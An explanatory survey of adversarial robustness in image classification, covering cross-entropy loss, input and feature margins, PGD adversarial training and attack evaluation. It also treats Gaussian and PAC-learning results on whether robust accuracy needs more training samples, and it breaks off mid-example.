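# Cross-entropy loss, sample complexity and adversarially robust classification

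## Adversarial examples, the cross-entropy loss and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that a classifier gets wrong although it differs from an ordinary input by no more than a stated small amount. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces the subject to two 2013 papers, one by Christian Szegedy and colleagues and the other by Battista Biggio and colleagues. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a small neural network recognised 99.2% of handwritten test digits, but only 6.4% after one computed adjustment to each image. Researchers have since argued about whether the fault lies in the amount of training data or in the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

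Much of the evidence comes from three datasets of small images. MNIST has 70,000 grey-scale handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 pixels square, with 50,000 for training. SVHN has digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, with about 73,000 in its main training set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) still tests on all three.

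### Budgets and robust error

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change δ that an attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l-2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.031) in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l-2 norm. Some changes fit within one budget but not the other. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l-2 length of about 1.7, well over the l-2 budget, while changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the l-2 budget but far exceeds the l-infinity budget.

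For a classifier f and a random labelled image (x, y), two error rates follow:

standard error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error = P[ f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus the standard error and the robust error, respectively. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, robust error is never lower than standard error. The definition relies on the assumption that no allowed change alters what the picture shows, and researchers choose ε small enough for that to hold.

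### From pixels to a loss

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and ship, and an image of only two pixels, x₁ and x₂. A neural network passes the image through its layers, and the output of the last layer but one is a list of numbers called features. Suppose that here they are

h₁ = 3 + 60(x₁ − 0.5) and h₂ = 1 + 20(x₂ − 0.5).

The final layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features. Let the weights be (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (0, 0) for ship, so that the logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ are h₁, h₂ and 0. A picture of a cat with both pixels at 0.5 then has logits 3, 1 and 0, and the classifier picks cat because it has the largest logit.

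The softmax converts logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, so here −log 0.844 = 0.170. For a cat one can rewrite it as

loss = log( 1 + exp(z₂ − z₁) + exp(z₃ − z₁) ).

The cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change it, but multiplying them all by a constant does. Croce and Hein (2020) take this sensitivity to scale into account when designing attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

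| Change to the final layer | Logits | Probability of cat | Loss | Smallest l-infinity change that alters the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | 0.170 | 0.025 |
| add 100 to each logit | 103, 101, 100 | 0.844 | 0.170 | 0.025 |
| multiply by 2 | 6, 2, 0 | 0.980 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| multiply by 10 | 30, 10, 0 | almost 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.025 |

Once a network classifies its training images correctly, the true class has the largest logit on each of them, so scaling up the logits always lowers the loss, though never to zero. The last column stays the same because multiplying every logit by ten does not move the boundary between cat and dog.

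That boundary is close enough that darkening the first pixel by 8/255 and brightening the second by 8/255 crosses it. The logits become 1.12, 1.63 and 0, so the classifier now predicts dog. The probability of cat drops to 0.33 and the loss rises to 1.10.

### Input margin and feature margin

The distance from an image to the nearest point with a different label is its input margin. For the cat, the logit lead over dog is 2, and an l-infinity change of size t can reduce it by at most (60 + 20)t, so the margin is 2/80 = 0.025. In the l-2 norm it is 2/√(60² + 20²), about 0.032. An image with margin γ keeps its label under every change smaller than γ, so the margin is the quantity that matters for robustness. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) points out that computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks.

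Among features the same distance is easy to compute, because the last layer is linear. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give the formula for an image that the classifier puts in class i:

feature margin = the smallest value, over the other classes j, of (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

where wᵢ is the weight vector of class i. For the cat this is 2/√2, or 1.41. A Lipschitz constant connects it to the input. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. The two-pixel feature map has L = 60 in the l-2 norm, so no image change shorter than 1.41/60 = 0.024 can carry the features across the boundary. The true l-2 margin, 0.032, is indeed larger. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this guarantee for networks in general.

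A large feature margin doesn't show that an image is robust unless L is controlled. Multiplying both features by ten raises the feature margin to 14.1, but it also raises L to 600, and the image is exactly as fragile as before. Even with L fixed, a larger feature margin doesn't guarantee a larger input margin, because the bound can be looser for some images than for others. A dog with pixels 0.4 and 0.51 has features −3 and 1.2. Its feature margin of 1.2 is smaller than the cat's, but its l-2 input margin of 0.06 is nearly twice as large, because the features change slowly in the direction of the nearest boundary. The guarantee can be very weak for real networks. In an ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues examined, the computed bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find.

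Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the input margins of 19 robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks with an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. They compared these margins with the gap between the two largest logits, which is proportional to the feature margin when the class weights are equally far apart. The rank correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 and was at least 0.68 in 17 of the networks, so the logit gap is often a fair guide to the input margin in networks that already have some robustness. One of the two networks with a weaker correlation has 63.89% robust accuracy, among the highest in the group.

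### Adversarial training

If the worst allowed change is the problem, one can train on it. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. With θ for the network's weights and L(θ, x, y) now for the loss, it reads

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. In the example, the inner maximum raises the loss from 0.170 to 1.10. Replacing the factor 60 in the first feature with 30 leaves the cross-entropy of the unaltered cat at exactly 0.170, so ordinary training does not favor either network at this image. However, the worst-case loss falls to 0.58, the l-infinity margin rises to 0.04, and no change within the budget alters the predicted label.

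Real networks do not permit an exact solution of the inner problem. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, since it raises the loss):

1. Start at the image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and move every pixel by a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its limit.
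4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

For the cat image, the loss has slope −9.4 in the first pixel and +2.3 in the second, so each step of 2/255 darkens the first and brightens the second. The classifier still classifies the image as a cat after three steps, but as a dog after the fourth. Further steps change nothing, because both pixels have reached the limit.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven such steps per image. Their wide network reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against PGD could end up giving the same answer for every image.

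### Why measured robustness tends to be too high

An adversarial example may exist even when an attack fails to find one. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, notes that exact robust accuracy is NP-hard to compute even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore report accuracy under some attack, which can only equal or exceed the true figure. The network with 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD scored 50.0% under seven steps and 56.1% under a single step.

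The search can fail on networks that aren't robust. For example, if we multiply the cat's logits by 100, they become 300, 100 and 0. In single-precision arithmetic, the softmax probabilities then round to exactly 1, 0 and 0, and the gradient of the loss is zero. PGD starting from the image never moves, so the tester records a robust classification, even though a change just above 0.025 still turns the cat into a dog. Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are useless to an attacker in this way.

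Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They list warning signs of masked gradients, including a one-step attack that beats a many-step one and a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one. They recommend testing each defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed specifically for that defence.

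Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run unaltered. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size;
- the same search on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits;
- a search for the smallest change that alters the label;
- a random search that uses no gradients.

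An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The scale-free loss divides the lead of the true class by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, with a minus sign. For the cat it is −2/3, before and after multiplication by 100. (AutoAttack itself uses a variant aimed at one wrong class at a time.)

One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy search but only 40.22% under all four attacks combined. For 48 of 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Robustness figures from before 2020 therefore need re-testing before they can be used to support any explanation.

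RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. It fixes the datasets and perturbation limits, and it excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at test time, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. AutoAttack can still overestimate robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a model that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% after they restarted the random search 30 times. RobustBench's maintainers therefore treat adaptive attacks as a complement to AutoAttack and publish the lowest known robust accuracy for each model.

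*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% standard accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% standard accuracy. Robust accuracy has risen from about 45% to about 75% over nearly a decade of work.

### Two explanations

One explanation is too little training data. A robust classifier has to be correct throughout a small region around each image, and 50,000 images may be enough to learn the labels of the images but not of the regions around them. A theorem that gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed for Gaussian data supports this idea. The leaderboard is also consistent with it, since Croce and colleagues report that models trained with extra images do clearly better. However, those models also have better standard accuracy, so their advantage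 does not by itself show that robustness in particular requires more data.

The other explanation is that cross-entropy is the wrong loss. It can fall towards zero while the boundary stays close to the images, as happens with the cat. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu (2019) trained a linear classifier with the two-class version of the loss to separate the zeros and ones of MNIST. The smallest margin in the training set kept growing, but the average margin shrank, even after the classifier had stopped making training errors. Most digits ended up nearer the boundary than early in training. Critics of cross-entropy have proposed replacements, such as the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, which pulls the features of each class towards a fixed point.

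Experiments can distinguish between the two explanations. If a lack of training data limits robust accuracy, more images should raise it even with the same loss. If the cross-entropy loss is the limit, a better loss should raise robust accuracy on the same images, and the gain should hold up under an adaptive attack.

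## Two Gaussian classes: when robust accuracy needs more samples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved the theorem on Gaussian data that supports the scarce-data explanation. They compared two sample complexities: the number of training examples a classifier needs to reach a given standard error with high probability, and the number it needs to reach the same robust error. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs of cats and dogs, so they used artificial data with a known distribution.

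### The Gaussian model

A data point in the Gaussian model is a list x of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A fixed vector θ* holds the means of the d coordinates for class +1, and −θ* holds the means for class −1. Each coordinate also carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

x = yθ* + σg

where g is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The data form two round clouds centred at θ* and −θ*, and a larger σ makes them overlap more. Schmidt and colleagues set the length of θ* to √d, so a typical coordinate has a mean of about 1 or −1. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, which is a budget in the l-infinity norm.

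One simple way to learn from n examples is to multiply each point by its label and take the average:

w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ) / n

The classifier then labels a new point x by the sign of w·x, the sum of its coordinates weighted by w. Multiplying each training point by its label gives θ* plus noise, so the average of these products, w, equals θ* plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate.

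### Why one sample is enough for standard accuracy

Suppose there is only one training example, so that w = θ* + σg. A new point multiplied by its own label is θ* + σg′, with fresh noise g′. The classifier is right when the product of the two vectors, called the score here, is positive:

score = d + σθ*·g + σθ*·g′ + σ²g·g′

The signal is d. The two middle terms are typically of size σ√d, and the last is typically of size σ²√d. If σ = c·d^(1/4) for a constant c, the last term is about c²d, so the signal is about 1/c² times as large in any number of dimensions. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues sketch a shorter version of this argument in *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023). Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the one-sample classifier has a standard classification error of at most 1% whenever σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4).

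A single example gives little information about any one coordinate. With a mean of 1 and σ = 4, the example has the correct sign in only 60% of coordinates. The classifier still works because the mistakes are independent and largely cancel when it sums thousands of coordinates.

An attacker can stop the errors in the weights from cancelling. The most damaging change moves each coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the score. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d| is the l-1 norm of the weights. Noise in the weights makes this norm larger because absolute values can't cancel, so the attacker gains from every coordinate that the classifier has learned badly.

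Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give the exact robust error of any linear classifier on Gaussian data. In this model it is

robust error = Q( (w·θ* − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds t, and ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. Setting ε to zero gives the standard error.

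### An example with 10,000 coordinates

Let d = 10,000, σ = 4 and ε = 0.5, and let every mean be 1. The table gives typical values for the averaging classifier.

| Training samples | Signal w·θ* | Attacker's reduction ε‖w‖₁ | Noise σ‖w‖₂ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,450 | 1,650 | over 99.9999% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 11,980 | 1,200 | over 99.9999% | 5% |
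| 4 | 10,000 | 8,960 | 890 | over 99.9999% | 88% |
| 16 | 10,000 | 5,830 | 570 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

After one sample, each weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 4, and the average absolute weight is 3.29. The attacker can lower the score by 0.5 × 32,900 = 16,450, which moves the average score from 10,000 to −6,450. This is almost four standard deviations below zero, so nearly every point has an adversarial example. Without an attack, the same classifier's error rate is below one in a billion.

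With 16 samples, the noise in each weight shrinks to 1 and the average absolute weight to 1.17. The attacker can now remove only 5,830, and the remaining 4,170 is more than seven times the noise.

The formula also shows where √d comes from. When noise dominates the weights, ‖w‖₁ is about dσ√(2/(πn)), so the attacker's reduction exceeds the signal until n passes (2/π)ε²σ², which is about 2.5 in the example. If σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), the required number of samples grows in proportion to √d. With a million coordinates and σ = 12.6, it rises to about 25, while one sample still gives excellent standard accuracy.

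### The bounds

Schmidt and colleagues prove that the averaging classifier reaches 1% robust error with one sample if the budget ε is at most d^(−1/4)/4. For larger budgets, up to ε = 1/4, a constant times ε²√d samples are enough. The version with explicit constants uses 64ε²√d samples and requires σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32, which is about 0.31 for 10,000 coordinates. The example above has more noise and a larger budget than the proof allows, so its figures come directly from the error formula.

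They also prove that no other method can do much better. For this lower bound, they draw each coordinate of θ* from a standard Gaussian and set σ to a constant times d^(1/4). Any learning algorithm that receives fewer than about ε²√d / log d samples has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost the one half that a classifier gets by giving every input the same answer. The bound applies to neural networks as well as linear classifiers, whatever the training loss or amount of computation. At a fixed ε, robust accuracy therefore needs √d times as many samples as standard accuracy, up to a factor of log d.

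### How the lower bound works

The proof compares what an algorithm can infer about the class means with what an attacker can erase.

1. Multiply each training point by its label. The algorithm now has n noisy copies of θ*, with average z.
2. Work out the posterior distribution of θ*, meaning its distribution given the training data. It is Gaussian, with mean m = n/(σ² + n) × z. When n is much smaller than σ², the factor in front is small and m lies close to zero.
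3. Predict where a new point will fall. Given the training data, a new point from class +1 has a Gaussian distribution centred at m. A new point from class −1 has a distribution of the same shape centred at −m.
4. Suppose that no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value. The attacker may then subtract m from every point of class +1 and add m to every point of class −1. Both classes now have the same distribution, centred at zero.
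5. Take any classifier. If it answers +1 on a share p of this common distribution, it errs on a share p of class −1 and on a share 1 − p of class +1. The average is one half for every p.
6. Calculate how often m is small enough. Before anyone sees the data, each coordinate of m is Gaussian with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)). The largest of d standard Gaussian numbers stays below 2√(2 log d) with probability at least 1 − 1/d. The condition in step 4 therefore holds with at least that probability whenever n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d).

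Setting σ² proportional to √d gives the stated bound. The vector m contains all the information about which Gaussian belongs to which class, and with few samples, m is small enough to be within the perturbation budget.

The attacker in this proof computes one shift for each class from the training data, without using the classifier, and the same shifts defeat every classifier trained on those data. Schmidt and colleagues relate this to transferability, the observation that an adversarial example made for one neural network often fools another. The argument also applies without an attacker if the class means move by up to ε between training and testing.

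The bound's explicit constants are weak. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, ε²σ² / (8 log d) is about 0.05, which is less than one sample and therefore excludes no sample size. With ε still at 0.5 and σ at 0.4 × d^(1/4), the bound reaches one sample only at about ten million coordinates, where the averaging classifier needs roughly 80 samples. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) later derived the exact lowest robust error for each sample size in this problem and the learning rule that attains it.

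### Binary data and thresholding

Neural networks had already reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST by 2018, which seems at odds with a general need for more data. Schmidt and colleagues looked for an explanation in the dataset's pixels, most of which are almost fully black or white. In their Bernoulli model, the coordinates of each data point and of the vector θ* are all +1 or −1. Each coordinate of a data point matches the corresponding coordinate of yθ* with probability 1/2 + τ, so a small τ makes the classes hard to tell apart.

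One sample again gives at most 1% standard error, provided that τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). Linear classifiers again need many more samples for robustness. When τ is of order d^(−1/4), any algorithm that outputs a linear classifier needs at least about ε²d / log d samples. No linear classifier is reliably robust when ε exceeds 3τ, so the largest budgets that matter are of order d^(−1/4), and the requirement for them is again of order √d / log d.

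A small change to the classifier removes the need for extra samples. Before applying the weights, the classifier replaces every non-negative coordinate with +1 and every negative one with −1. An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate that starts at +1 or −1, so thresholding restores the original point exactly. The one-sample classifier therefore has the same error with or without the attacker.

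When d = 10,000 and τ = 0.2, 70% of coordinates match the class. The one-sample linear classifier has an average score of 1,600 and an l-1 norm of 10,000, so a budget above 0.16 makes this average negative. Even the ideal linear classifier, with weights θ*, has a negative average score when the budget exceeds 0.4. Thresholding protects the one-sample classifier against every budget below 1.

The Gaussian and Bernoulli models are thus equally easy for standard classification, but robust classification takes about √d times as many samples in the Gaussian model and no extra samples in the Bernoulli model. The Bernoulli model seems to need more data only when classifiers are restricted to linear ones. Likewise, when a network seems to need more images to become robust, the problem may be an unsuitable architecture.

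Schmidt and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST by replacing the first layer of a convolutional network with a fixed one. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, the new layer outputs max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)). The first output minus the second is 0 for every pixel below ε and 1 − 2ε for every pixel above 1 − ε. A later layer can therefore compute a value that stays the same when an attacker darkens a white pixel or brightens a black one by at most ε.

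Networks with this layer needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, the layer brought even ordinarily trained networks close to the best robustness known at the time. The tests used 20-step PGD, which gets no gradient from a flat region, so an adaptive attack might lower some of these figures. But the flatness does protect pixels that are exactly black or white. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where most pixels have intermediate values.

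### Experiments on images

Schmidt and colleagues took their motivating example from CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a wide residual network, which classified nearly all the training images correctly under attack. On test images, its standard accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%. The robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy on the training set and on the test set, was about 50 percentage points. A network of the same kind trained on MNIST showed only a small gap.

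These figures show that the network was large enough, and the training procedure good enough, to find a classifier that resisted PGD on the 50,000 training images. That resistance did not carry over to new images, which is the usual symptom of too few examples.

To measure the effect of sample size directly, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each subset contained the same share of every class, and each larger subset included all the images in the smaller ones. SVHN was especially useful because its additional images bring the total above 600,000. They trained on every subset with several perturbation budgets, then attacked the networks with 20-step PGD at several test budgets and recorded the best accuracy for each combination.

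On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of standard accuracy. Part of this difference is automatic, because a classifier's robust accuracy cannot exceed its standard accuracy. The SVHN curves are more informative, because additional images kept improving robust accuracy well after standard accuracy had levelled off.

Schmidt and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Their experiments support this for the networks and training method they used. They did not vary the loss, so we can't tell from the curves whether training with another loss would have required fewer images.

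### What the theorem leaves open about images

The lower bound is an average over all possible vectors θ*, so an algorithm that starts with the right assumptions can beat it on particular data. For instance, an algorithm in the 10,000-coordinate example might be designed for means that are either all 1 or all −1. One labelled example is enough to tell which, because its coordinates add up to about 10,000 or −10,000, with noise of only 400. The algorithm can then give every coordinate the same weight, and its robust error is negligible after that single sample. Convolutional networks have some assumptions about images built in, such as that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that adding more prior knowledge of this kind could make robust classifiers easier to learn.

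The number of samples needed also depends on the noise. If σ were 1 instead of 4 in the example, one sample would give weights as good as 16 samples gave before, and the classifier would already be robust. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in real image datasets may be much smaller than their theorem assumes. Photographs also don't form two round Gaussian clusters, and no one has measured a σ for CIFAR-10 that would let us use the theorem to calculate how many images are needed.

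The theorem bears on the dispute about the loss because its bound covers every loss. In the Gaussian model with too few samples, replacing cross-entropy therefore cannot help. Experiments are needed to determine whether CIFAR-10 is in a comparable position. The extra samples may not need labels, since Dan and colleagues cite three 2019 papers in which unlabelled data make up the shortfall.

### Sharper rates for Gaussian data

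Schmidt and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes with a particular separation and the same noise in every direction. Dan and colleagues allowed any means, any covariance matrix (the noise in each coordinate and the correlations between coordinates) and perturbation budgets in any norm. They measured excess robust error, which is a classifier's robust error minus the lowest robust error any classifier could have if the distribution were known.

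Their main quantity is an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, written s here. It is the distance between the two class means, in units of the noise, after the attacker has shifted each mean as far towards zero as the budget allows. The lowest possible robust error is Q(s/2). In the 10,000-coordinate example, the attacker can reduce the mean of every coordinate from 1 to 0.5, so s falls from 50 to 25.

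The ordinary signal-to-noise ratio can predict the robust one poorly. Dan and colleagues compare two pairs of Gaussian classes, both with noise of standard deviation 1 and an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 6/√d. The class mean is 6/√d in every coordinate for the first pair, and 6 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere for the second. Both means have length 6, so standard classification is equally easy. In the first pair, the attacker can cancel the mean completely, which leaves a robust error of one half. In the second, the attacker can shorten the mean by only 6/√d, and for large d the best robust error is about one in a billion.

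Dan and colleagues show that the best achievable excess robust error is of order

exp(−s²/8) × d/n

up to terms of lower order in s. The corresponding rate for standard error has the same form, with the ordinary ratio in place of s. The number of coordinates and the number of samples therefore enter both rates in the same way, and the price of robustness lies in the exponential factor. For l-2 attacks and unit noise, the robust rate is at most a constant factor slower when ε is small compared with 1/‖θ*‖₂. With larger budgets and well-separated means, it can be slower by a power of d or even by a factor exponential in d.

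This result is consistent with the √d factor because the two theorems cover different ranges of n. Dan and colleagues attain their rate by estimating the covariance matrix and inverting it, which requires more samples than coordinates. Schmidt and colleagues studied the case of far fewer samples.

The averaging classifier also has a flaw that more data can't fix. As n grows, its weights approach θ*, which minimizes standard error but not always robust error. In one simulation by Dan and colleagues, with 50 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the mean was 1.1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the other 49. The attacker can cancel those 49 coordinates entirely, so the best robust classifier ignores them and has a robust error of 15.9%. The averaging classifier keeps using them, and its robust error levels off at 19.9%. Dan and colleagues' method avoids this by subtracting the attacker's best shift from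 the estimated mean before computing the weights.

More data can even harm the standard accuracy of robust classifiers. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied adversarial training on Gaussian data and other simple problems. Additional examples lowered the standard error when the attacker was weak but raised it almost from the start when the attacker was strong. For attackers of intermediate strength, the error fell, rose and fell again as examples were added. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) describes a related effect, in which extra data widen the difference in standard error between robust and ordinary classifiers.

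### Two results from 2026

The √d factor also appears with in-context learning, where a trained transformer learns a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, analysed a simplified transformer that receives labelled points from two Gaussian clouds and must classify another point under an l-2 attack. To come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, it needs one example for standard prediction and on the order of √d examples for robust prediction. Adversarial training on earlier tasks doesn't remove this difference, because each new task has its own unknown directions.

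Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the Gaussian assumption. They require only that the probability of each label changes smoothly with the input, that it is seldom close to one half, and that the data are spread fairly evenly over a cube. They compare a classifier's robust error with the lowest possible standard error. Let β be the degree of smoothness, equal in all directions, and let α be larger when fewer inputs have a label probability near one half. If αβ is below 1, the best achievable difference is, up to constant factors,

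n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

where ε is an l-2 budget. The first term is the usual rate for standard classification. The second doesn't depend on n, and it remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

The second term arises where the more likely label switches back and forth within a narrow region. A classifier can ignore the switches and make ordinary errors, or follow them and leave every point near a boundary open to attack. Robustness therefore adds a fixed amount of error that more examples do not remove, but it does not slow down learning in this setting, at least when the number of dimensions stays the same. Schmidt and colleagues found their gap by letting the number of dimensions grow, so both results can hold.

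### Classes with room between them

Two Gaussian classes always overlap, so even the best classifier makes some errors. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, argue that many real tasks have well-separated classes, and they study data on which some linear classifier has no robust errors. The gaps in sample complexity found by Dan and colleagues depend on a difference between the lowest possible robust error and the lowest possible standard error. On separated data both are zero, so any gap must have another cause.

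They found such a gap when the classes are only just far enough apart. For every learning algorithm, there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected robust error after n samples is at least a constant times d/n. On the same distribution, the maximum-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the training points of both classes, has a standard (non-robust) error of order 1/n. The comparison assumes that the diameter of the data is at most a fixed multiple of its l-2 margin.

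A two-dimensional example shows why robust accuracy can need more samples. Suppose each data point is surrounded by its set of allowed perturbations, and the two enlarged classes almost touch. Many straight lines separate the original points and give perfect standard accuracy, but only one has no robust errors. To find it, an algorithm needs points near the edges of both classes, and the number it needs grows with the dimension. General bounds for linear classifiers do not reveal this difference because they are set by the worst distribution for each task, where robust and standard learning are equally hard.

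The gap closes when space remains between the enlarged classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues combined adversarial training with the perceptron, an early learning rule for linear classifiers. For each training point in turn, their algorithm computes the worst allowed perturbation for the current weights. If the perturbed point is misclassified, the algorithm multiplies it by its label and adds it to the weights. The expected robust error is at most a constant times ρ²/n, where ρ is the diameter of the enlarged classes divided by the l-2 margin between them.

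The bound can depend on d through ρ, even though d doesn't appear in the formula. The set of l-infinity perturbations around a single point has an l-2 diameter of 2ε√d, so the bound is independent of dimension only if the leftover margin grows at least as fast as √d. If the leftover margin stays fixed while the number of pixels increases, ρ² grows in proportion to d, and the guarantee again requires more samples in higher dimensions.

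## Learning under any distribution: when robustness needs no more samples

The results on Gaussian and separated data apply to particular kinds of distribution. Learning theorists more often look for guarantees that hold for any distribution. In 2026 they proved that, for guarantees of this kind, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more samples than ordinary learning.

### PAC learning and the VC dimension

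PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A learning algorithm, or learner, works with a fixed class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and receives n random examples from an unknown distribution. A PAC guarantee gives a sample size after which the learner's error is, with high probability, at most ε above the lowest error in the class. The same sample size must work for every distribution. Here ε does not denote the perturbation budget.

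*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) gives the corresponding definition for robust error. Each input x has a perturbation set, which contains every version of x that an attacker may present. For images, it usually contains all images within the perturbation budget of x, but the theory allows any set.

Thresholds on a line are a simple class, in which the threshold t labels a number +1 if it is at least t and −1 otherwise. Suppose the negative examples fill the range from 0 to 0.4, the positive ones fill the range from 0.6 to 1, and an attacker may move each number by less than 0.1. The threshold 0.5 then makes no robust errors. This is the realisable setting, in which some classifier in the class has zero robust error. If the attacker may move each number by 0.2, every threshold makes some robust errors. The agnostic setting allows for this by requiring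 only that the learner's robust error be within ε of the lowest in the class.

The required sample size depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two points +1 and the larger −1. Intervals, which label the points inside them +1, have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. For linear classifiers that take the sign of w·x, the VC dimension equals the number of coordinates, which is what d meant for Gaussian data.

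For standard error, the best possible sample size is of order d/ε in the realisable setting and d/ε² in the agnostic one, plus a term for the desired confidence. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, these are 1,000 and 100,000 examples, ignoring constants. A learner can get close to both rates by choosing whichever classifier in the class makes the fewest training errors.

That learner is proper, meaning that its output always belongs to the class. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote. For example, [0, 1], [3, 4] and [0, 4] are all intervals, but their majority vote labels two separate stretches +1, [0, 1] and [3, 4]. Standard PAC learning does not need improper learners when the VC dimension is finite.

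### Zero robust training error is not always enough

Robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM) chooses the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Adversarial training is a practical approximation to it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that robust ERM can fail however many training examples it has, even when the class has VC dimension 1 and contains a perfectly robust classifier.

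A version with three images, A, B and C, shows how this happens. All three have the label +1, and their perturbation sets do not overlap. The class has three classifiers, one for each image. Each classifier mislabels one altered copy of its image and labels everything else +1. The data contain only two of the three images, in equal proportions.

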